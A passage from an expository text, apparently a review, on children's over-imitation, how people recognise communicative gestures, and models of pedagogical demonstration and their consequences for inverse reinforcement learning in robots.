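The chimpanzees copied the useless step with the opaque box, where they couldn't see what it did, but mostly skipped it with the clear box. Those who started with the clear box kept skipping the step when they moved to the opaque one. The children copied the step with both boxes.

Children of this age know enough about causes to spot a useless step, so ignorance is not an obvious explanation for copying it. A wish to please someone who is watching is not an obvious explanation either. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room. The children still copied the useless step, but even with her gone they may have thought the game was about copying her.

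The contrast with chimpanzees is easy to exaggerate. The study was small, and although its chimpanzees stopped copying when they could see a shortcut, *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* reports that chimpanzees have a significant capacity for copying local traditions.

### A lamp lit with the forehead

Copying an odd action is sometimes more reasonable than it looks. In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff found that infants who had seen an adult light a lamp by touching it with her forehead did the same, though their hands would have worked better. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) repeated the experiment with a blanket around the adult's shoulders. Among 14-month-olds, 69% copied the head touch when her hands lay free on the table, compared with 21% when she was using both hands to hold the blanket.

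They called this "rational imitation". An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some reason, so the head touch is worth trying, whereas an adult whose hands are full has no better option. An inverse planner could make a similar inference, since a person who chooses an awkward action over an easy one presumably gains something by it.

Two of the same researchers, Király and Gergely, later criticized this explanation in *Beyond rational imitation*, written with Csibra. They object that it counts both copying and not copying as rational, so no result could refute it. They propose that infants copy the odd action because the adult appears to be teaching them. Eye contact and calling the infant by name are ostensive cues, which signal that an act is meant for the observer. On this account, these cues lead infants to expect something worth learning, even if they can't see what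 the action is for.

To test this, they showed 69 infants the head touch in one of two ways. For some, the adult called the infant's name and made eye contact between touches. For others, she came in during play, got the infant's attention with a buzzer, and never looked at or spoke to the infant. Infants copied more when her hands were free than when they were full, but only if she had communicated with them. Few of those who copied used their foreheads. Most used a mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned toward the lamp, as if they had learned "use your head" rather than a particular movement.

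The adult who communicated had also stayed in the room during the infants' turn, so they might have copied to please her. A second experiment, with 45 infants, made this less likely. Infants copied a communicative demonstration a week later, with no significant difference by whether the adult was in the room. They copied much less when she had stopped just short of the lamp and it had not lit up, so a cue that the act was meant for them was not enough without a visible result.

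The blanket may have reduced copying in the original study by distracting the infants. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes an experiment in which infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. About 70% then copied the head touch even when the adult's hands were full. Király and colleagues reply that distraction should have had the same effect when the adult didn't communicate, and it did not. But their own theory also predicts little copying when the adult's hands are full, so it doesn't explain the 70%.

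### Mistake, custom or friendship?

Perhaps children misunderstand how the object works. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed that when children see an adult do something on purpose, they automatically treat it as necessary for the result. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, found some evidence of this kind of mistake. They gave 131 children aged nine and ten a minute to get a sticker out of a bottle, then showed them a video of an adult preparing to get the sticker out. In one version, she bent one end of a pipe cleaner into a useless loop and the other end into a useful hook. In the second version, she put a piece of string around the bottle before making the hook.

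Children copied the useless step more often when it involved the same tool as the useful step, and also when they had failed at the task themselves. Both results suggest that children copy more when they are unsure what works. Effort could also explain the first result, since bending a pipe cleaner you are already holding is easier than picking up a piece of string.

Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, since children also copy steps they consider silly. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight simple tasks, such as getting a toy duck out of a box after watching an adult tap the lid twice and open it. They asked the children to be as quick as possible, yet 62% copied at least one useless step. The children then rated how silly each step was on a scale from 1 to 5. On average,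 they rated the useless steps 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. Children who had copied a step rated it slightly sillier than those who had not, whereas we would expect the opposite if they had copied it because they thought it was necessary.

Children might instead take the step as a custom, like clinking glasses before a drink. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (Wang and Meltzoff, 2020) describes a study in which an adult touched each bead to her forehead while making a necklace. Children copied this only if they had heard something like "everyone here always does this". According to Marsh and colleagues, children also protest when someone else leaves out a useless step, which would be odd if they saw the step as the adult's personal quirk.

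But custom doesn't explain why touching the box matters. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, point out that children often copy useless steps performed on the box that holds the reward, but rarely copy steps that don't touch it, such as clapping. Either kind of step could be a custom. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, expected children to copy a useless step more after seeing two people coordinate to perform it, because the coordination would make the step look more like a convention. Their 101 children, aged three to six, copied at similar rates whether they had watched one person or two. This is weaker evidence against the custom explanation, since children may not think that working together makes something a custom.

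Children may also copy to be like the adult, or to be liked. Rizvanović and colleagues describe a study by Nielsen and Blank (2011) in which one adult opened a box efficiently and another added useless steps. Four- and five-year-olds copied the useless steps more when the adult who had added them was in the room. However, Frick and colleagues note that children also copy useless steps when they are alone and think the experiment is over.

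Schleihauf and Hoehl tested whether children would copy someone they had reason to dislike. Children aged about five each drew with three experimenters. One experimenter tore up another's picture, and the third gave the victim a new one. Then either the vandal or the helper showed the child how to get a marble out of a clear box, adding four useless steps. The children copied the vandal as much as the helper.

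Next, the other adult showed the child how to get the marble directly. Children in both groups then copied the useless steps less. Those who had seen the helper perform the steps still did them more than children who had seen no demonstration, but those who had seen the vandal perform them did not. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy without much thought, and consider whom they want to copy once they know there is a choice. We can't tell from this experiment whether the children were avoiding the vandal or following the helper, because the adult who showed the shortcut also differed between the groups. Still, the idea could explain why copying sometimes looks automatic and sometimes social.

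### Does eye contact make children copy more?

If children copy because they think someone is teaching them, ostensive cues should increase copying. The head-touch study supports this, but studies of older children support it less.

Wang and Meltzoff tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, China. Before producing a result with an unfamiliar object, an experimenter performed three unnecessary acts, such as stroking a doorbell with a makeup brush. She smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly with some children, but spoke neutrally and kept her eyes on the object with others. These cues did not significantly affect copying, but whether the children had handled the object beforehand did.

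Wang and Meltzoff expected this, because they think Chinese parents use such cues less when they teach. The study had no Western group for comparison, so it can't show that culture was the reason. The neutral experimenter also seems to have told the children that she would go first and they would go next, which may have been enough to make them treat the demonstration as meant for them.

Marsh and colleagues found that children who watched a live adult copied an average of 2.9 out of five useless steps, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video, and the difference was larger among older children. But the older children copied less when the adult had made eye contact just before the useless step. Every demonstration included one glance of about a second, and in the "no eye contact" demonstrations it came before a useful step instead.

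Marsh and colleagues suggest that the glance may have made older children think about the step and notice that it was pointless, but they had predicted the opposite effect, and the one they found was modest. A glance can draw an observer's attention to an act without indicating how to interpret it. Mothers in the snack studies also looked their toddlers in the eye before a pretend bite.

### What the teacher knows

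Children can also work out which steps matter by comparing several demonstrations. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone making a peanut butter sandwich. If you watch once, you might think that wiping your hands is part of opening the jar, but after watching several times, you may notice that the person always turns the lid and only sometimes wipes their hands.

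In their experiments, an adult performed five sequences of three actions on a toy that sometimes played music. In one version, the toy might play after "squish, pull, shake" and "flip, pull, shake" but not after sequences without "pull, shake", which suggests that only the last two actions matter. In other versions, only one sequence made the toy play, or every sequence did and all ended in the same action.

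In the first experiment, the adult said she didn't know how the toy worked and was trying things out. In the second, she said she knew and would show the child. Each condition had 27 children, mostly aged about four. The table shows counts of what they did on their first try.

| Who demonstrated, and what seemed to make music | All three actions | Last two | Last one | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
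| Adult who didn't know: one sequence of three | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Adult who didn't know: the last two actions | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Adult who didn't know: the last action | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Adult who knew: the last two actions | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

When the adult didn't know how the toy worked, how much children copied depended on the evidence about which actions were needed. Seven children did only the last two actions when those seemed to be enough, although they had never seen anyone do them without the earlier ones. No children did this when the adult said she knew how the toy worked, even though the evidence was the same.

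Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this with a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer which sequences of actions cause the music. With the settings that best fit the first experiment, a sequence of three actions has a prior probability of about 31% of being a cause, compared with 10% for two actions and 3% for one. This means the children behaved as if adults seldom do anything unnecessary, which makes it reasonable to copy extra steps. That is close to the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

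A knowledgeable teacher makes it more credible that the whole longer sequence is needed, because if two actions were enough, she would probably have shown only two. The model predicted this shift without any new settings. But the experiment changed both what the adult knew and whether she was teaching, so it can't separate their effects. Also, almost half of the children she taught did neither the longer sequence nor the two actions alone.

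Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children learn the intended material quickly but also leads them to consider fewer possibilities.

### Inferring goals from a copied step

Suppose a home robot watches a child tap a box twice, open it and take out a toy duck. If the robot assumes that every deliberate step serves the goal, it will conclude that the child thinks tapping helps. It would be right that the child wants the duck, but it could be wrong about what the child believes, because many of the children in Marsh and colleagues' study would have tapped the box too and then called the tapping silly. If the robot then tapped every box before opening it for the child, it would also be over-imitating.

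In Király and colleagues' first experiment, all the infants lit the lamp with their hands first, including those who later used their heads. These infants had already found an easier way, so the head touch is poor evidence that they thought using their heads was necessary.

A robot being taught has a related problem. If the adult looks at the robot before tapping the lid, the robot may infer that the demonstration is meant for it, but not whether the tapping matters. It could watch several demonstrations to see whether the box ever opens without a tap. But if the adult taps every time, the robot would have to try opening the box without tapping to find out.

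## How do people recognize a movement that is meant as a message?

When an adult taps the lid of a box before opening it, the tap does nothing to the box. The robot in the last example treated the tap as part of the job, but the adult might have been knocking to get somebody's attention. People often wave, nod and wink to communicate, and these movements change the physical world only if someone sees them and responds.

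Psychologists have mostly given two explanations for how we recognize a movement meant as a message: the person gives ostensive cues, such as eye contact, or we already know the gesture. But adults can recognize new gestures without ostensive cues. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that we also reason about goals. On their account, a movement looks like a message when we can quickly tell that it has no goal in the physical world.

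### The anthropologist and the helicopter

Royka and colleagues tested this with seven-second videos of a white dot moving on a green background. The dot stood for an anthropologist on an island who was either doing a task or communicating with a helicopter overhead. Participants rated how likely it was that she was communicating, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

The first measure of how unusual a path was came from its length:

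rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end ÷ distance traveled)

Someone who walks straight to a place scores 0, someone who walks 30 meters to reach a place 10 meters away scores 0.67, and someone who ends up back where they started scores 1. Across 23 paths, rarity and the average rating correlated at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication with new participants. In a second study, ratings rose when the dot repeated its path, even though the total distance stayed the same. *Movement as a message* reports similar experiments, in which repetition affected judgments independently of inefficiency, and a path's visual complexity did not explain the judgments.

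The third study showed some of the paths again with lakes close on both sides, so that the anthropologist could hardly have walked any other way. The average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, and the replication found a similar drop. When people judge whether a winding path is a signal, they therefore also consider whether the land explains it.

Participants might have called the strange paths communicative only because they couldn't think of anything else. To check, Royka and colleagues asked other people to suggest what the anthropologist was doing, without mentioning communication, and to rate how hard it was to answer. Difficulty correlated with rarity at 0.10 in the original study and 0.38 in the replication. Neither relation was significant in their regression analysis, but 0.38 is large enough to suggest that a lack of alternatives may explain part of the effect.

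### Inefficient or inexplicable?

The distance measure is flawed because it can give high scores to movements with ordinary goals. Someone who walks to a shed for a rake and comes straight back scores 1, and someone who zigzags toward a door scores well above 0 even though they are plainly going to the door. Royka and colleagues therefore distinguish movements that are merely inefficient from "rare" ones, which people would seldom make in pursuit of any practical goal.

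Their computational model captures this difference with a version of inverse planning:

P(*W* | *a*) ∝ Σ P(*a* | *g*) × P(*g* | *W*) × P(*W*)

Here *a* is the movement, *W* is the hypothesis that the person has some practical goal in this environment, and the sum runs over every such goal *g*. The model multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior, as in ordinary inverse planning, but then adds the results instead of comparing them. Participants had no information about where the anthropologist might be going, so the model treated all goals as equally likely.

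To take an example with invented figures, suppose a woman in a kitchen could be heading for the fridge, the door or the bin, each with probability 1/3. If she wants the fridge, she walks straight to it with probability 0.6 and takes one particular wobbly route with probability 0.03. Neither route makes sense for the door or the bin, so summing over the three goals, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 0.2 for the straight walk and 0.01 for the wobbly one. Now suppose she takes two steps toward the fridge and two steps back, three times over. If this has probability 0.00001 under each goal, the sum is also 0.00001. Compared with the straight walk, the wobbly route makes the practical explanation 20 times weaker, and the pacing makes it 20,000 times weaker. A movement only has to fit one goal fairly well to look practical, which is why a clumsy walk to the fridge doesn't look like a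 message.

As written, the formula scores only practical explanations. It doesn't describe how someone would move to communicate, so a low score shows that a movement is unusual but not that it is a message.

The model's final scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. The model underestimated how communicative people found paths that retraced themselves, and overestimated this for paths that wandered toward one part of the island. Royka and colleagues explain both errors by how quickly a path stops looking practical. Turning back rules out a destination early, while a wandering path looks practical for some time, and the final score ignores this difference. Without these two kinds of path, the correlation rose to 0.90. Removing the cases a model handles worst usually improves its fit, so the direction of the errors is better evidence than the rise, though it comes from only six paths.

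### Hands that wipe nothing

Royka and colleagues then filmed a woman who stopped stirring a bowl, made a hand movement and went back to stirring. The movements came from ordinary acts, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In some versions she made the movement in the wrong place, where it could not achieve anything. In others she repeated it three times, and in others she did both. Her eyes were never visible. Participants in the United States rated the displaced and repeated movements as more communicative. Their ratings of how weird the movements looked did not follow the same pattern.

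The researchers also tested the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Participants watched two videos, one showing the ordinary movement, and chose the one in which they thought the woman was communicating. With the same videos, American students chose the displaced movement 84% of the time and the repeated one 91% of the time. In San Borja, a nearby Bolivian town, the figures were 61% and 76%, and among the Tsimane' they were 56% and 63%. All three groups chose these movements more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but the tendency was slight among the Tsimane'. Royka and colleagues suggest that people who know less about experiments may show this tendency less clearly, or that the groups understood the task differently.

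A less direct question gave clearer results. When the woman made a displaced movement three times, Tsimane' participants inferred on 79% of trials that someone else was in the room. When she made the ordinary movement, they said on 68% of trials that she was alone. But the analysis left out 26 Tsimane' participants who gave the same answer every time, which probably made the difference look larger.

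In all the rating studies, participants also knew that about half of the videos showed communication. A robot in a kitchen would see far more ordinary actions, such as wiping, than communicative ones, such as waving, so it would need stronger evidence before classifying a movement as a message.

Context can also hide a message. Royka and colleagues mention people who scratch an eye with their middle finger so that they can make a rude gesture and deny it. The denial is plausible because scratching an itch is a practical goal, which the gesture would otherwise lack.

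### Turning a knob that isn't there

A friend is driving you with the music on. Her phone rings, and as she answers it she twists her fingers in the air as if adjusting a knob. You turn the volume down. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, use this example to argue that a gesture communicates partly because it lacks a practical goal and partly because the viewer recognizes the action it imitates. The driver's fingers aren't turning anything, but you had to recognize the act of turning a knob to understand her. Koko's slurp from an empty mug worked the same way.

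Gong and colleagues compare two theories. In the parallel theory, practical and communicative explanations compete, so the less a movement looks like a practical act, the more it looks like a message. They group the work of Royka and colleagues with this theory. In the envelope theory, the message contains a practical act, and observers have to recognize the act to understand the message.

To test them, Gong and colleagues filmed an actress performing 30 actions, such as twisting a cube or opening a snack. She made each movement the same way three times: holding the object, with the object on the table within reach, and with no object. Thirty students watched one-second clips, rated how communicative each one was from 1 to 7, and wrote down what she was doing. Each student saw each action only once.

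| Where the object was | Average rating | How often viewers named the right action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table, within reach | 5.29 | 85% |
| Not there | 3.87 | 42% |

Ratings were highest when the object was present but not being used. The parallel theory predicts that they should be highest with no object, since nothing in the scene then supports a practical explanation. When the cube is in the woman's hand, twisting it explains the whole movement. When it is lying on the table, viewers can see what she is imitating and also that she isn't doing it. When there is no cube, more than half of them can't name the act, so the message has much less content. Within each of the last two conditions, the actions that viewers recognized more often also got higher ratings, as the envelope theory predicts.

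Gong and colleagues let participants decide what "communicative" meant, so some may have given high ratings to clips in which it was easy to tell what was going on. That could explain why recognizable actions scored higher, and why a woman simply twisting a cube got a rating above the middle of the scale. It can't explain the peak, though, because viewers recognized the action most often when the object was in her hand.

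### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The theories disagree less than their names suggest. Both teams found that a movement looks less communicative when something in the scene explains it, such as lakes beside a path or a cube in the hand. Twisting the air is useless whether it is done beside a cube or at an empty table, so the account of Royka and colleagues predicts that it should look more communicative than twisting a real cube in both cases. The prediction held only for twisting the air beside a cube.

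The instructions may explain why. Royka and colleagues said that the woman in their videos came from a remote island, so participants had no reason to expect to understand her gestures. A movement they couldn't interpret could still be a message in a code they didn't know. Gong and colleagues gave no such story and asked viewers to imagine sitting opposite the actress, where a gesture they couldn't interpret would be a poor message. The movements also differed. The clearest cases in Royka and colleagues' videos were performed three times in a row, while Gong and colleagues' clips lasted one second. Showing Gong and colleagues' clips with the island story would help separate these explanations.

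A third experiment supports the idea that nearby objects help people find meaning in a gesture. In *Unpacking the Ontogeny of Gesture Understanding*, Wakefield, Novack and Goldin-Meadow (2017) showed visitors to a Chicago science museum one of three films and asked them what had happened. In the films, a woman sorted four balls into boxes, made the same movements above the balls without touching them, or made the movements at an empty table. All the adults who saw her touch the balls described her as moving them. When she moved her hands above the balls, 60% said that she was representing something, for instance by pretending to sort the balls, and 20% just described her hands moving. At the empty table, the figures were 25% and 70%. There were only 20 adults in each of these last two groups, but the difference is large.

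The 339 children, aged four to nine, found meaning in the empty-handed movements less often. Only 22% of those who saw the balls, and 13% of those who saw the empty table, said at first that the woman was representing something. This is surprising because much younger children can respond appropriately to an adult who pretends to pour, though explaining a stranger's gesture may be harder than joining in a game. The children's first answers also understated what they could see in the movements, since the overall share rose from 17% to 31% after further questions.

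A movement can carry a message and serve a practical goal at the same time. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treated the two as alternatives, although a person can hammer a nail while showing someone how to hammer. In a game from *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), one player had to move a token to her own target by a route that also told her partner where his target was. He found it 87% to 88% of the time when she moved the token off the direct path into his target and back out, but 29% to 42% of the time when she merely passed through it.

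### Moving for its own sake

The adults who saw hands moving over an empty table mostly just described the movement. They may still have seen a goal, since Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, argue that people can take the movement itself to be the goal. In their experiment, adults watched a cartoon character, Tim, jump, slide left, jump, slide right, and so on. When there were colored balls and boxes around him, all 26 participants said he was sorting the balls. When he made the same movements in an empty space, 49% of 102 participants said he intended to make the movements, for example "to jump and roll around". Another 32% suggested a goal beyond the movement, such as trying to see over something.

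The people who named the movement itself as the goal seem to have believed it. When asked about Tim's next move, 84% of them expected the pattern to continue. Among those who had named an outside goal, 58% did, which is close to chance. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim through the same movements while he slept, and nobody said that he intended them.

Schachner and Carey explain the results with Bayes' rule. The goal of making exactly the observed movement always fits, whatever the movement is. But the prior probability has to be spread over a huge number of possible movements, so each gets very little. An outside goal that predicts the movement is therefore a more probable explanation. They compare this to a computer that prints either even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two is the better guess. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even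 numbers and only six powers of two above 1, so if each rule picks at random from these, two such numbers favor powers of two by about 69 to 1.

A third experiment tested whether people see movement as the goal only when no outside goal explains it. Tim held a star near a box with a star on it. None of the 30 participants said jumping was his goal when he only jumped toward the box, but 33% did when he jumped toward it and then away. Further trips back and forth made no reliable difference, perhaps because one reversal had already made the box an unlikely destination. In the island studies, by contrast, more repetition made the anthropologist look more communicative.

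The same question can arise in inverse reinforcement learning, because a learner can explain a useless movement by assuming that the person likes making it, as with the cook's hand-washing. Schachner and Carey's participants used this kind of explanation only after practical ones had failed. A learner that followed the same rule but didn't consider teaching would still conclude that the cook likes the extra washing, because it would have no better explanation.

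People consider whether somebody is watching. In another study by Royka and colleagues, participants explained a movement as communication when an observer was present, though they would otherwise have taken the movement as its own goal. People also consider whether the person meant to communicate. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025), a cartoon animal turned toward one of two tables and asked for a toy using a made-up word. One table held a single toy, and the other held the same kind of toy plus a new one. When the animal turned to the table with two toys, participants chose the new toy 74% to 80% of the time, presumably because they reasoned that it would have turned to the other table if it had wanted the familiar kind. When the turn was not an intentional part of the request, they chose the new toy 53% to 64% of the time.

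Schachner and Carey offer another explanation of over-imitation. A child who taps the lid of a box may have concluded that tapping was part of the adult's goal. They cite a study by Carpenter and colleagues (2005) in which infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping much more often when the mouse ended up at an empty spot than when it went into a house, as we would expect if they took the hopping as the goal only when there was no house to explain it.

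### Dance, ritual and play

Seven of Schachner and Carey's 102 participants who saw Tim in the empty space said that he was dancing, three that he was exercising and one that he was performing a ritual. Nobody gave these answers when there were balls to sort. Schachner and Carey suggest that the ideas of dance, exercise and ritual all build on the idea of movement as a goal, and that people add other knowledge, such as how dancers usually move. A dancer performing on a stage can move both for the sake of the movement and to impress an audience.

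Royka and colleagues suggest that an act looks like a ritual when observers can't find a practical or communicative reason for it. A useless act can still be informative when several people do it. If two people take the same strange detour to a well, one has probably copied the other, whereas two people who take the shortest path may have nothing to do with each other.

Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, found signs of this reasoning in 15-month-olds. The infants watched two animated characters, one of which took the shortest available path to a target while the other took a needlessly long one. If a third character only watched, infants later looked longer when it approached the inefficient character, which suggests that they had expected it to prefer the efficient one. If the third character had followed both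 along their paths, infants looked longer when it approached the efficient one. The infants may have been responding to how predictable the characters were rather than how efficient they were, and a detour through a cartoon maze is very different from a ritual. Still, the results suggest that infants can see a social meaning in copying that they don't see in the act alone.

Children also associate play with wasted effort. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) showed 24 children, aged three to six, pairs of characters with the same task. For instance, one character picked up sticks from the ground, while the other jumped for sticks out of reach in a tree. When asked which character was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient one in all three stories, and nine more chose it in two. In later experiments, children made needless effort when asked to play, but acted efficiently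 when simply asked to get something done.

Chu and Schulz point out that the inefficient characters were also more interesting to look at, and that children might equally have chosen them if asked who was being naughty or silly. Pretending also doesn't require wasted effort. The father at the tea party can bring his cup to his mouth by the shortest route, so an observer who looked only for inefficiency would miss the pretense. To recognize it, the observer would need the other signs that toddlers use.

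## How does behavior change when it is meant to be watched?

The father at the tea party raises his cup partly so that his daughter can follow the game. Anyone who knows they are being watched can likewise choose movements partly for what an observer will conclude from them. Ho and colleagues, who gave the example of the cook with the raw chicken, built a mathematical model of this behavior. The model starts with an observer who takes every action literally, then calculates how a helpful person would act in front of that observer.

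### From doing to showing

Someone who is only doing a task follows the Boltzmann rule, which gives each whole path a probability under a given reward function. We can call this probability Doing(path | reward).

Now suppose an observer assumes that the person is only doing the task, and thinks all the reward functions are equally likely beforehand. After seeing the path, Bayes' rule gives the observer's belief:

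Observing(reward | path) = Doing(path | reward) ÷ Σ Doing(path | reward′)

The sum runs over every reward function the observer is considering. A person who is showing imagines what this observer would conclude from each available path, and favors the paths that lead to the truth:

Showing(path | reward) = Observing(reward | path)^α ÷ Σ Observing(reward | path′)^α

This time the sum is over the available paths. The exponent α controls how strongly the person favors informative paths. When α is zero, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always take the most informative path.

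As an example with invented figures, suppose a woman is heading for either goal X, up and to the right, or goal Y, nearly straight to the right. If she wants X, going up first is as good as going right first, so she does each half the time. If she wants Y, she goes right first 90% of the time.

| First move | Probability if she wants X | Probability if she wants Y | Observer's belief in X | Chosen to show X, α = 1 | Chosen to show X, α = 3 |
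|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 70% | 93% |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 30% | 7% |

After seeing a woman go up, the observer believes she wants X with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. When α is 1, a woman showing that she wants X goes up with probability 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. Going up gets her to X no faster, and is the better choice only because she would probably not have gone up if she had wanted Y.

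Teachers choose examples in a similar way. If you pick three even numbers at random from a fixed set, with repeats allowed, you are as likely to get 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202 in that order. But a student who saw only 2, 2 and 2 might think that "even number" means "the number two", so a teacher would choose the more varied examples.

A weakness of the model is that its showing formula leaves out the effort a path takes. Effort matters only indirectly, through what the observer expects and because the model excludes very long or very improbable paths. This can produce odd results. When α is 1, a woman showing that she wants Y goes right first 79% of the time, less often than if she were simply going there.

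Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, fixed this by giving the person two things to care about at once:

reward for showing = reward from the task + κ × change in the observer's belief in the truth

The weight κ is the most points the person would give up to move the observer from certainty in the wrong answer to certainty in the right one. If κ is 10 in the example, going up instead of right is worth 10 × (0.83 − 0.36), or almost five points. The woman would therefore go up even if that scored four points less than going right, but not if it scored six points less. If κ is zero, she is just doing the task.

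Both versions assume that the person knows how the observer thinks. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), a paper on robots that make their plans easy for people to read, argues that a robot has to plan with the observer's understanding of the situation, which may differ from its own. The same applies to a person showing something to a robot. If the observer doesn't know that goal Y exists, it learns nothing from seeing the person go up first. A person who imagines a human observer may also emphasize things that a robot doesn't need or can't see.

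### What people do when they show

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move around a grid with three possible goals. They told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and said their bonus would depend on how well the partner did.

For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would favor a particular route into the goal. They took it on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task, even though the partner would see them reach the goal either way. In the model, the route still matters because the observer allows for a small chance that they reached the goal by mistake.

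For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but zigzagging was more common among people who were showing. Ho and colleagues suggest that, because players could not move diagonally, these people zigzagged to look as if they were heading directly for the goal. If so, the model leaves out people's ideas about what looks purposeful.

The second experiment was about teaching a rule instead of a place. The 58 participants crossed a grid of white and colored tiles to reach a yellow goal. Each of the three colors, orange, purple and cyan, could be safe or dangerous, and participants lost two points for stepping on a dangerous tile. This made eight possible reward functions, and participants knew which one applied. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch them and then apply what that person had learned to a different grid. On the same grid, the observer could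 have copied the path step by step without learning the rule.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it walked over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between two safe colors. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

The two groups won about the same number of points, so the detours didn't noticeably lower anyone's score. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how much people will give up to show something. Outside the experiment, showing can have a real drawback, as when a cook loses time by washing their hands twice.

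In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) made participants give up more points for showing. The 80 participants lost one point for every step and ten for landing on a red tile, and won 50 for reaching the goal. Green tiles could make them jump two squares instead of one. On some rounds the green tiles were strong and did this three times out of four, and on others they were weak and did it once in four. Participants in the showing group won or lost another 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the green tiles were strong or weak.

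People who were showing jumped more, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on a red tile. A risky jump is informative even if it fails, because few people would try to clear a red tile if they thought the green ones were weak. But only an observer who thinks about what the jumper expected can learn this. The researchers also modeled people showing to an observer who learned only from how the jumps turned out, and this model predicted more jumps but not more risky ones. The risky jumps therefore suggest that people were counting on their partners to work out their intentions.

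The extra effort helped human observers. In the tile task, new participants had about 1.5 times the odds of judging a color correctly after watching someone who was showing. In the jumping task, the odds more than doubled.

### When a detour looks like a preference

Ho and colleagues also ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the paths from the tile task. The algorithm assumes that everyone is only doing the task, but it learned the true reward function better from people who were showing. A path that wanders over orange tiles provides evidence that orange is safe, which is largely missing from a straight path to the goal over white tiles.

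However, Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive value. It could infer that orange was harmless or harmful, but not that the person liked it. When someone walked back and forth over orange, the best available explanation was that orange was harmless, which was correct.

Without that restriction, a learner could also consider that the person enjoys standing on orange. This would explain the pacing better, because a person who thinks orange is harmless gains nothing by going back to it. The enjoyment would have to be small, or the person would never leave for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, standing forever on a tile worth *v* points per step is worth about 100*v*, so *v* would have to be below about 0.1 for a ten-point goal to be worth more. But even a small liking for orange would be the wrong conclusion, and a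 robot that reached it might add orange flooring the person doesn't want.

So the detours helped this algorithm partly because its designers had already ruled out the mistake that detours can cause. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues describe a parent who folds shoelaces to look like bunny ears while teaching a child to tie them. A home robot that mistook the ears for part of the task might try to make every lace look like a rabbit.

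People may also change their choices when they know that a machine is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even if it cost them a few dollars.

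These players were showing, in the sense used here. Someone who rejects a low offer in order to teach a machine about fairness might otherwise have accepted it, so a machine that treated that choice as typical would overestimate how much the player normally sacrifices for fairness. The players also kept seeking fair splits after learning that their choices no longer trained the AI, which Kool sees as a sign of habit. That makes the error harder to define, because by then the players really did behave that way.

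Telling people about the training may therefore change the data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In* that asking for consent could also change who provides the data, since people who agree to AI training may differ from those who refuse.

### Acting for an audience

A person who is showing wants the observer to infer their true goal, so the formula for showing includes their true reward function. An actor, however, can aim for any impression, including a false one. Chandra and colleagues used a kitchen world with a robot and cheese to make short animations designed to give viewers a chosen impression.

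Their program searches for a script, which consists of the starting positions and everything that happens on each turn. To depict a helpful robot, it looks for the script with the highest value of

Σ P(robot is helpful | everything shown up to turn *t*)

where the sum runs over the turns. The probability is the belief of a simulated viewer, who watches the animation and does inverse planning. A script scores highly if the viewer is convinced early and stays convinced. The program tries 500 random starting positions, and from each one it builds the script turn by turn, choosing whatever raises the score most. In the 15-turn animation it found, the cheese sets off toward the pink tile, and the robot pushes it there and steps back.

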